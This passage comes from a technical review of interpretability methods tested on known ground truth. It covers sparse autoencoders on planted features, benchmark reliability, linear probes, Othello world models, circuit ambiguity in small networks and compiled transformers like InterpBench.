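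Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 of up to 0.88, but explained relatively little variance. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. They select latents one at a time, always taking the one closest to what remains unexplained. The calculation above uses the same procedure, which works even with random directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more variance while its MCC and F1 fell.

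The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE probably help because the features form trees. An ordinary SAE can represent a dog with one active latent instead of two by using one latent for "animal but not dog" and another for "dog" that includes the animal direction. This is called *absorption*. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the general latent can then be inactive even when the general property is present. A small nested dictionary has too few latents to give every kind of animal its own, so it needs one for animals in general.

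Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last, with an average best cosine of 0.31 when 20 latents were active, against 0.64 for TopK. This ranking is hard to compare with that of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not report TopK. Korznikov and colleagues also kept the settings from their own experiment, did not require one-to-one pairs, and may have used larger dictionaries. TopK averaged 0.83 with 100 active latents, which 4,096 latents could not achieve across all 16,384 features, because a latent split equally among four nearly perpendicular directions has a cosine of about 0.5 with each. It therefore remains unclear which design recovers features best, even on a shared benchmark.

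### Is the encoder to blame?

One explanation for the failures is that in superposition, an encoder generally can't find weights that respond to one feature and ignore all the others, because each feature's direction is a combination of others. It can find such weights if there are no more features than dimensions and the directions are independent. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, for a model with noise and features that are either on or off. If a feature's direction partly overlaps another's, no function of a single weighted sum gives the correct probability that the feature is active.

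Their alternative, BeFOND, revises its estimate over several steps. Once one feature accounts for part of the activation, that part no longer counts as evidence for another. Ordinary training also learns rare features slowly because it updates their directions less, and BeFOND corrects for this. On SynthSAEBench it recovered the dictionary better than one-pass SAEs, and its advantage grew with overlap.

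However, the encoder is unlikely to be the main obstacle in the standard benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used labels to train a probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. Each probe had the same form as one latent's encoder, a weighted sum and a threshold, and the probes reached an average F1 of 0.97. Good encoder weights therefore exist, but SAE training did not find them. Vafaii and colleagues cite a consistent result: step-by-step inference with an SAE's existing dictionary failed to close the gap in recovery, because the dictionary itself was wrong.

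### When the dictionary is the wrong size

Even a perfect SAE with 4,096 latents must leave out three quarters of the 16,384 features. As with the missing factors discussed earlier, these omissions do not lower MCC, which measures only how closely each latent matches some feature.

Training for reconstruction does not produce clean copies of the planted directions, though. Suppose an SAE has one latent for two perpendicular features of strength 1, and the second feature fires half the time that the first does and never without it. If the latent's direction is d₁, the average squared error when the first feature is active is 0.50. The best single direction reduces this error to 0.19, and it has a cosine of 0.85 with d₁ and 0.53 with d₂. The latent can still fire exactly when the first feature does, which gives an F1 of 1 despite the imperfect direction. More training would not correct the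 direction, because the mixture has a lower reconstruction error than d₁.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and argue that new designs should aim to recover features cleanly even with too few latents. That goal is reasonable if researchers want to label and edit single latents. It also means that part of the shortfall on SynthSAEBench comes from a conflict between the training objective and the score, rather than from a failure to optimise the objective.

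Small dictionaries also give disproportionately many latents to frequent features. Song and colleagues planted 800 features in ten clusters of 80 and trained SAEs with 80 latents. The number of latents for a cluster grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4. The top cluster was ten times as frequent as the bottom one, so this formula gives the top cluster about 38 latents and the bottom cluster one or two.

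A dictionary can also be too large. With 160 latents for 80 features, MCC was 0.95, but two SAEs trained from different random starts had an MCC of 0.77 with each other. Several latents can match one feature about equally well, and which of them the SAE learns depends on the run. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a wider dictionary provides more candidate directions without establishing that they are the model's features.

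Song and colleagues propose using this agreement between runs to evaluate SAEs on language models, where the true features are unknown. They measured agreement of up to about 0.80 for TopK. The average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent. Disagreement is reasonable evidence that an SAE has not found a definite set of features. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has found the true ones, because in the example with one latent, every run would arrive at the same mixed direction.

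### Using planted features to test the benchmarks

Researchers can also use planted features to test whether the measures they use on language models are reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard set of such measures. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests and checked whether better SAEs scored higher. He also included a perfect SAE, made from the true directions and firings of the 4,096 most frequent features.

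The first test, sparse probing, determines whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. The second, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), deletes the latents most important to one concept's probe and checks that the probes for related concepts still work. The third, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a probe that confuses two concepts, such as a profession and a gender, and measures how much the probe improves when the unwanted concept's latents are deleted. Each test has a setting for how many latents it uses or deletes. The table gives the tests' rank correlations with MCC for features that the SAEs should cover.

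| Test | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (4 and 16) | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10 and 500) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10 and 500) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

With 35 SAEs, a correlation within about 0.33 of zero could be chance. TPP at its usual setting of 10 therefore shows no sign of tracking recovery, and it correlated better (0.42) for features that the SAEs were too small to cover. SCR looks acceptable at 10, but the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because a perfect SAE stores the unwanted concept in one latent, so deleting nine more can only do damage, while an SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents benefits from all ten deletions.

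Chanin found related problems on Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown. With 500 latents deleted, both TPP and SCR scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. He recommends abandoning both tests. The case against them is strong because independent evidence from planted features and from a real model agrees.

Sparse probing passed, but it can only identify poor SAEs and can't tell decent ones from good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This limitation may be why random baselines come so close to trained SAEs on the test. Chanin could not check the interpretability and editing measures this way because they need text, and the planted directions don't come with any.

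### Planted in which coordinates?

These verdicts all assume that the experimenter planted the features realistically. Xiao and Wilson show that much can depend on one easily overlooked choice. A language model's last step multiplies the activation by a matrix, the *readout*, to get a score, or logit, for every possible output. The readout stretches some directions more than others. If it stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the logits as an equal error along the second. An SAE trained on logits therefore concentrates on the first direction.

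Dividing out the stretching loses no information, so it might seem a harmless improvement. Xiao and Wilson planted 16 directions in eight dimensions, two active at a time, and trained SAEs with and without the stretching. The largest stretch was 100 times the smallest. The scores are average matched cosines:

| Features planted | SAE trained on stretched data | SAE trained with stretching removed |
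|---|---|---|
| Before stretching | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| After stretching | 0.84 | 0.48 |

The two scores of 0.84 must be equal because the SAE receives the same data in both cases. The drop to around 0.5 is the informative result, and is roughly what 16 random directions would score in eight dimensions. In a longer run with features planted before stretching, removing the stretching raised recovery from 0.506 to 0.913.

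The stretching affects more than the weighting of errors. When Xiao and Wilson corrected only the weighting and left the inputs stretched, recovery rose from 0.48 to 0.63. Correcting both raised it to 0.82. They also predicted which treatment would give higher recovery from the geometry of the training data alone, and they were right for all 36 new pairs of runs.

In three real language models, SAEs trained without stretching reconstructed the unstretched activations better in all 18 settings, and SAEs trained on logits reconstructed the logits better in 17. Nobody knows in which of these two coordinate systems, if either, a language model's features are sparse. SynthSAEBench starts from directions drawn evenly from the whole space, so a ranking of SAEs on such data might not hold for a real model whose features lie in some directions more often than others.

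### Concepts planted in text

Researchers can avoid choosing coordinates by planting concepts in text and using a real model to produce the activations. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar that sets each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. The grammar provides labels for these concepts but no true feature directions, so they scored the latents' activations against the labels, using MCC and the DCI scores.

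Labelled probes had a clearly higher MCC than the SAEs unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a probe's accuracy usually kept improving until it used about ten of them. The finding that most latents responded to only one concept rests on DCI-D. Joshi and colleagues found that surplus latents can inflate this score, and an SAE has far more latents than these sentences have concepts. The finding that each concept was spread over many latents does not depend on DCI-D, and it matters for anyone who wants to edit a model by changing one latent.

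Mueller and colleagues tried such edits, strengthening the latent most correlated with each concept. This changed the target concept as intended, but it also changed others. For every kind of SAE they scored, the average effect on the target was smaller than the combined effect on unrelated concepts, even though the latents had appeared cleanly separated based on their correlations.

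## Whether the network computes with what was recovered

As Mueller and colleagues' edits showed, a close match between a recovered variable and a true one does not establish what the variable does inside the network. Researchers who recover a variable often conclude that the network computes with it, but that conclusion needs more than a good match. The usual argument has four claims:

1. A simple formula recovers the variable from the activations.
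2. The variable organises the activations, so it is more than one of many things a formula could extract from them.
3. The network's output depends on the variable in the way the true process implies.
4. The network carries out the procedure the researcher has in mind, and not a different one with the same results.

A probe's score supports only the first claim.

### What a successful probe leaves open

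Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, describe two very different networks that give the same probe result. In one, the activations are close to a flat image of the true variables z:

activation = Wz + μ + ε

Here W is a matrix, μ is a constant, and ε is a remainder that is uncorrelated with z and small compared with Wz. They call this a *linear world model*. The other network computes many curved functions of its input, and a weighted sum of them can reproduce z, but also many other things. This does not require training, because with enough random functions, some weighted sum will approximate almost any smooth target.

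To tell the two apart, they first run the regression backwards, predicting the activations from the variables. The *reverse predictivity* is the share of the activations' variance that this regression explains. Suppose an activation has ten independent entries. One is z, with a variance of 1, and the other nine have a variance of 4 each. A probe recovers z perfectly, but z explains only 1/37 of the total variance, or about 0.03.

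That number should be compared with the maximum possible, because a single variable cannot explain all the variance of ten independent entries. It can explain at most the share of the leading principal component, here 4/37, so z explains a quarter of the maximum. In general, r variables can explain at most the share of the r leading components, and Kutluozen and colleagues report reverse predictivity as a fraction of this maximum.

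Their next diagnostic, *spectral concentration*, rescales the r leading components to equal variance and averages how much of each is a linear function of z. In the example it is zero, since the leading component does not depend on z. Finally, they fit a probe under one condition and test it under another.

A simulation shows why the probe alone is not enough. Kutluozen and colleagues drew two hidden numbers from a square, scrambled them with 256 fixed random cosine functions and fed the result to a small network. A probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network once it had about 100 units. At 1,024 units, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.99 for one trained to output the two numbers with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, it was 0.78 for the trained network. The penalty matters because a network can read a number from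 a faint signal only by multiplying that signal by a large weight.

The 0.78 also shows a limit of the diagnostic. That network learned to output the two numbers, so its output depends on them, yet a good part of the network's variance is unrelated to them. A low reverse score rules out a linear world model, but the network may still use the variable.

Pretrained image models fall between the two cases. Kutluozen and colleagues rendered cartoon scenes of four people and two animals in two visual styles, and looked for the 12 position coordinates in the activations of DINOv3. A probe reached an R² of 0.88 on the pretrained model, while a probe with a well-chosen penalty reached 0.66 on an untrained copy. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. In one of the two styles, this came to 35% of the ceiling for the pretrained model and 5% for the untrained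 one. Within the DINOv3 family, probes decoded the positions better from larger models (R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914), but the positions accounted for a smaller share of the variance (down from 0.257 to 0.169). The share probably fell because the larger models represent more of everything else.

The transfer test is harder to interpret. When the probe moved from one style to the other, its average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one. Both models lost about the same amount, so the gap between them remained. Kutluozen and colleagues treat the persistence of this gap as their strongest evidence of learned structure. But even after they rescaled the probe's output to suit the new style, its R² in the pretrained model was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

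These diagnostics suit networks trained on a known process better than they suit general image models, because the experimenter can list all the variables that good prediction requires. The transformers trained on five independent factors probably come close to a linear world model, since their activations used hardly more dimensions than the beliefs require.

The variance along a direction is still a poor measure of whether a network uses it, because the network's output can depend on a low-variance direction and ignore a high-variance one. Probes can also pick the wrong direction when a better one exists, as in Emneby and colleagues' re-analysis of Mess3. Testing whether a network uses a variable requires changing that variable inside the network and measuring the effect on the output.

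### Reading and changing an Othello board

The longest-running debate about whether a network uses what was recovered concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of its own colour. A move is legal only if it flips something. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a transformer that receives only lists of moves, such as "A4", without the rules or a board, and learns to predict legal next moves. In the synthetic data, moves are picked at random from the legal ones, so they reflect no strategy.

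The board is a convenient ground truth because the moves determine it exactly. According to the summary in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), non-linear probes classified each square as black, white or blank with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. Linear probes did hardly better than chance, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

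*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels instead of the probe. A linear probe could classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, with an error below 10%. Suppose +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a second number is +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A disc's colour is then the product of the two numbers, and no weighted sum of two numbers gives their product. The network had stored the board linearly in terms of whose disc it is, but the first linear probes were trained to identify each disc's colour.

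Neither probe shows that the network uses its internal board to predict moves. To test this, researchers edit the board inside the network. Suppose a row contains an empty square, then one of the opponent's discs, then one of the player's own. Playing on the empty square is legal because it traps the opponent's disc. If the researcher pushes the activations along the probe's direction until the middle disc reads as "mine", the move no longer traps anything in that row. A network that works out legal moves from its internal board should then stop predicting the move, provided no other line makes it legal. A network that relies on memorised move sequences should still predict it, because the input is unchanged.

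*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) requires that such edits produce a board that is possible in a real game and whose legal moves differ from those of the original board. Without the second condition, an edit with no effect would count as a success. The test then compares the network's predictions after the edit with the legal moves of the edited board.

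This is much better evidence than the activation swaps in Abdullah X's hidden Markov transformers, which were made at a point where the network had almost nothing left to compute. Here the edit concerns one disc and the prediction concerns other squares, so the network has to apply something like the rules to get from one to the other.

In the original experiment, the researchers edited the activations at several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that this does not fit the picture of a board that is complete at one layer and determines everything after it. The paper compares the residual stream to scratch paper, on which several layers gradually write the board while others already use it. Controlling the board may therefore take edits at several layers, even if one layer is enough to read it. This account is plausible, but editing several layers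 also makes it harder to tell which layer computes what. *MetaOthello* (2026), which edits the activations at every layer, acknowledges that this may be more than necessary.

*MetaOthello* trained transformers on several variants of Othello at once and fitted a separate probe for each variant. The probes for standard Othello and one other variant had only moderately similar directions, yet the standard Othello probe could edit the other variant's boards about as accurately as that variant's own probe. The similarity of two directions is therefore a poor guide to whether editing with them has the same effect.

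Yuan and Søgaard revisited the question with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of nearly 24 million synthetic games, every model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This is puzzling, because after a legal first move, the second is just another next-move prediction on the kind of game the models had trained on.

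Their main evidence, however, is about agreement between models. They looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, and the mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.93 on synthetic games. This looks like weaker support for an internal board than the earlier probes, though Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. They measured the similarity on models trained on only 20,000 games, which still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on synthetic data. Models with such high error rates are unlikely to represent the board accurately, so the high similarity probably comes in large part from the list of moves, which all the models share. Aligning untrained models in the same way would show how much.

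### Teaching the model a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use only a network's behaviour to test whether it computes with the state of a process. In what they call an *inductive bias probe*, they fine-tune a trained model on a very small new task and observe how it generalises. A model that has learned the state of a process should generalise by that state when it learns something new about the process, just as a physicist who knows Newton's laws needs few measurements to work out the forces in a new solar system.

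They first tested a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, using the true force for 1% of the observations in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 other systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not involve the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true state.

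A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, because the mass cancels out of the acceleration, so a model might be unable to predict forces however much it trained on orbits. The experiments mostly allow for this. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in each sequence, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. In the search for formulas, they supplied two true forces from every test system. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where the motion does reveal both masses, and got much the same result. The five strange formulas deserve less weight, though, because a search will return a formula even when the predictions are merely inaccurate. They do not show that the model follows five laws of its own.

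For processes with a finite number of states, the procedure is more exact:

1. Assign each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 sequences labelled by the state they end in.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

The model should always give the same label to sequences that end in the same state, and often give different labels to sequences that end in different states. Each property has its own score, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a model that gives every sequence the label 0 is perfectly consistent within states but never distinguishes between them.

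Vafa and colleagues applied this to Othello and to a *lattice*, in which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. In the table, the number before each arrow is for a network that learned the new task from scratch, and the number after is for a network first trained to predict the next move.

| Network | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
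|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the five-position lattice, the trained networks' top predictions were always legal, and training improved nearly all the scores. The scores were even higher on lattices with fewer positions. In Othello, most of the networks' top predictions were also legal (the paper says about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another), but the transformer generalised by board state no better than one that had not been trained on any games.

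Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks instead generalise according to the set of legal next moves. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, the boards it produced were often wrong but still allowed the correct next moves. In the labelling test, the models were also more likely to give two different boards the same label if they allowed the same moves.

However, a network that tracked only which moves are currently legal could not keep playing legally. On the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move, but after a step to the left, a walker from position 3 can go left again and a walker from position 2 can't. A network that never makes an illegal move must tell these positions apart somewhere, though perhaps not in its last layer, as with the beliefs in RRXOR. Fine-tuning on 100 examples may draw mainly on the last layers, in which case it would find the legal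 moves more easily than the full state.

### Does the test ask for too much?

A low same-state score does not show that a network fails to use the board to predict moves. The Othello transformer has access to every earlier move as well as to its internal board, and nothing in its training rewards it for discarding the order of the moves. If fine-tuning makes the network's outputs depend on that order, the same-state score falls, even if the network computes its legal moves from a perfect board.

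The score for different states can also penalize a network for representing the board well. Suppose a network represents each square by its own direction, as the linear probes suggest. A formula fitted to 100 labelled boards will then usually give the same label to two boards that differ in one disc, because one square changes the sum only slightly. The test labels even similar boards at random, so the score counts this as a failure. In Othello, all five networks score lower after training, as we would expect whether they represent the squares well or badly. Boards that allow the same moves probably also resemble each other more than average, and this alone could explain part of the evidence that the networks group boards by legal moves.

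The untrained networks' scores are suspicious too. Two openings can lead to the same board only if they use the same squares. To stop a network from exploiting this, Vafa and colleagues took 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders. But they also included the shorter sequences at the start of each opening, and many of the boards these produce can still be told apart by which squares have been used. A network that registers only the used squares could therefore do fairly well, which may be how an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

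Still, the test is fair for the more ambitious claim that a model has learned how a domain works, because people who make that claim usually expect the knowledge to help with new problems. Here the evidence from orbits is strong, because the comparison model shows that the task was feasible, and the lattice results show that a network can do well (the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92). In Othello, the networks with better scores also learned more easily to judge, for example, which colour has more discs, though five networks are few for a correlation.

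The edits show that the network's moves depend on directions that encode the board, which is therefore compatible with the fine-tuning finding that those directions do not automatically guide it in a new task. Reverse predictivity may explain part of the difference, because fine-tuning tends to pick up directions with large variance first. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest applying their diagnostics to the published Othello probes, which would test this directly.

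### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Edits can confirm that a network uses a variable without showing which algorithm the network runs, even when the process that generated its data is very simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits. The network was small enough for them to list and check every possible explanation of a certain kind.

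The first step was to search for *circuits*, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed. The search found 85 with perfect accuracy. The next step was to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values fit the activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

A unit can have more than one interpretation that fits its activations equally well. For example, its activation might be 0 when both input bits are 0, 1 when exactly one bit is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if a researcher counts everything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5.

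Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and searching for where the network might implement it. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both". For the inputs 0 and 1, the OR part is 1 and the AND part is 0, so the output is 1. Replacing the AND part with its value for the inputs 1 and 1 changes the algorithm's output to 0. Making the same replacement in the units that supposedly hold the AND part should change the network's output to 0 as well. The share of such replacements on which the algorithm and the network agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Testing only two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 placements in the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

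So even interventions, which are the best evidence that a network uses what was recovered, did not single out one algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement. Many of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by a connection or two that make no difference, so a researcher would treat them as the same explanation. Two bits also have only four combinations, which leaves little behaviour to test an explanation against. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they could not search the rest of it. Their basic finding still holds, because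 the explanations include different algorithms for XOR, not just variants of one.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts and controls the network's behaviour, in which case several can be good at once. It is a problem for scoring a method against a known answer, because the method may return a valid explanation that differs from that answer. These alternative explanations are similar to the equivalence classes for hidden variables, except that nobody has yet worked out which differences between circuits are harmless.

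### Discrete states from continuous motion

A network can also reproduce a process through a mechanism that does not resemble it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) trains recurrent networks to generate sequences like those of several HMMs. These networks receive random noise and have to turn it into symbols whose statistics match the HMM's, whereas the transformers in earlier sections observe symbols and predict the next one.

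The simplest target has two states. It switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step, and each state emits its own symbol 99% of the time. When Torre and colleagues switched off the noise, the network's activity always settled at a single point. This contradicts the natural guess that the network has one resting point per state and that noise occasionally knocks it from one to the other. With noise, the activity moved around a closed loop, slowly through two regions that each favour one symbol and quickly between them.

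Torre and colleagues traced the crossings to six units, three for each direction, which they call *kick neurons*. These units are off in the slow regions. Two larger groups of units, about 70 in all, accumulate the noise until it pushes one set of kick neurons over its threshold, and those kick neurons then drive the activity across to the other region. Torre and colleagues' interventions support this account. When they silenced the kick neurons or removed the noise that feeds them, the network stayed in one region. When they doubled the kick neurons' activity, the network overshot the other region. The same manipulation of unrelated units did not disrupt the switching.

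The loop, the build-up of noise and the kick neurons make the network switch. A method that sorts activations into two clusters would miss all three. It would still do well on this network, and the clusters would be real, so its user might conclude that the network contains a copy of the two-state chain.

The longer chains would mislead such a method more seriously. Torre and colleagues also used chains of three, four and five states arranged in a line, and found that the networks formed no additional slow regions. Instead, the networks produced the intermediate symbol probabilities by changing how the output reads the loop. A clustering method that expects five states would still return five clusters. However, the lack of additional slow regions may be due as much to the chains as to the networks. By the published formula, the middle states of the five-state chain last barely longer than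 one step on average, so a region where activity lingers would represent them poorly.

### Building the mechanism in

If the data cannot determine the algorithm, the experimenter can choose one and build it into the network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for transformers. It compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations on a single position into feed-forward layers, and operations that gather information from other positions into attention heads.

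One of their programs computes what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, it first marks each x, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Then it averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled transformer, a feed-forward layer does the marking and one attention head does the averaging. Of the 14 entries in the residual stream, twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fractions. An interpretability method that works should find exactly these variables in these places.

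The drawback is that such networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, note that most of their weights and activations are zero and that every variable has separate directions, so there is no superposition. A method could rely on these properties and then fail on a trained network, or it could fail on these networks and still work on a trained one.

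Gupta and colleagues therefore use the compiled transformer as a teacher. They assign each of its components to a component of a new, larger transformer and train the new one by gradient descent. During training they make the same replacements in both, as in the XOR example, and penalise the new network whenever its output differs from the teacher's. This method already existed, but it allows components without a counterpart in the program to influence the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a penalty that applies whenever a replacement in one of those components changes the answer. Several components outside the intended circuit had large effects without this penalty but only small effects with it.

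The result is InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits, nearly all of which come from compiled programs. Their weights have a distribution much closer to that of ordinary trained networks. However, the output changed when Gupta and colleagues set components outside the circuit to zero instead of giving them values from another input. They note that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but also that many researchers distrust this kind of test because a component can supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on.

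They used 16 of the transformers to compare methods that search for circuits automatically, scoring each by its AUROC for identifying the connections in the true circuit.

- ACDC, which intervenes on connections and keeps those that matter, did better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. A randomly chosen ACDC score was the higher of the two about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004).
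- Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, did poorly in its basic form.
- A refined version of it, with *integrated gradients*, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

Earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. Testing on networks with known circuits revealed a difference that those comparisons had missed. Gupta and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the refined gradient method as good as ACDC, because 16 networks are too few to show that two methods are equal.

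They also found a possible reason for the ranking that is unrelated to the methods' general merits. Training continued until the networks agreed with their teachers on every replacement in the validation data, which left the gradients very small. Small gradients would hurt the performance of methods that depend on them, and those methods might do better on a network with ordinary gradients. That possibility weakens the argument that a method that fails on InterpBench will surely fail on a large language model.

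Perfect agreement with the teacher also does not guarantee that the built-in algorithm is the only valid description, since two algorithms passed the same kind of test in the XOR network. The additional penalty rules out rival explanations that rely on components outside the circuit, but other descriptions of the circuit itself remain possible.

Building a known mechanism into a network is also harder than the size of InterpBench suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried to add 30 programs to InterpBench using the same training procedure. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the 29 trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. More tuning might fix some of the failures, since Gupta and colleagues had adjusted the strength of the additional penalty for each task. But if researchers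 keep only the networks that train successfully, the benchmark will favour algorithms that a transformer learns easily, and a method's score on it will be weak evidence of how well the method works on other algorithms.

Tan and colleagues also found problems in the original collection. One released network was defective, and 48 others each had the same circuit as one of eight networks they kept. A researcher who counts these duplicates as separate tests will be too confident in the result.

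The circuits had to be distinct because they served as training data. The method learns from 25 networks with known circuits to recognise the circuit in a network it has not seen. It reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 unseen networks, and still reached 0.926 without passing information between connected parts of the network. All 41 networks came from the same training procedure, which penalised components outside the circuit, so the method may have learned to recognise traces of that penalty. Networks that acquired their circuits through ordinary training would not have those traces.

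## Whether results carry over to other processes and to language models

Tan and colleagues tested their circuit finder only on networks produced by the same training procedure as those it had learned from, which leaves open whether it works on others. Any test on a known process raises a similar question, because researchers run such tests to learn about other networks and data. In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should state the conditions under which a claim about a model's internals is supposed to transfer. They cite a circuit that proved brittle on other data, although removing it had suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts.

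A result from a small synthetic test can face six changes, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. new random seeds for the same network and process;
2. new parameters for the same process;
3. a different kind of process;
4. a larger network;
5. realistic data, such as text;
6. a pretrained language model, which nobody trained for the test.

### From new seeds to larger networks

Most of the evidence concerns the first three changes. Farrugia-Roberts measured the steady improvement on Mess3, the three-state process whose belief states form a fractal, as an average over 16 seeds. The later rise in probe error comes from a single run, so it may be specific to that seed.

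New parameters often preserve a trend but change its size. When Abdullah X switched to a second transition matrix, recovery again got worse as the symbols revealed less. New parameters can also change which method looks best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied several properties of SynthSAEBench, their collection of artificial activations, and report that Matryoshka SAEs stayed ahead on feature recovery except when the features' strengths varied more from sample to sample. In that case, the standard SAE had the highest MCC. Nobody knows how much feature strengths vary in a language model, so we can't tell from the benchmark which ranking applies there.

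A different kind of process can require a different method. Shai and colleagues could recover beliefs from the last layer alone for Mess3, but for RRXOR they had to concatenate the activations of all layers. A researcher who had committed in advance to using only the last layer would have reported a failure on RRXOR.

There is little evidence about the effect of network size. Farrugia-Roberts's scaling study varied only the number of training steps, and hence the amount of data. Every network in the study had four blocks and about 142,000 weights, and Farrugia-Roberts leaves larger networks to future work. In the experiment with five independent factors, transformers kept the factored geometry when their residual stream grew from 120 to 480 dimensions, but larger recurrent networks departed from it somewhat. These increases in size are small compared with the gap to a language model. Gemma-2-9B,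 discussed below, has about 60,000 times as many weights as the Mess3 networks.

### When a failure carries over

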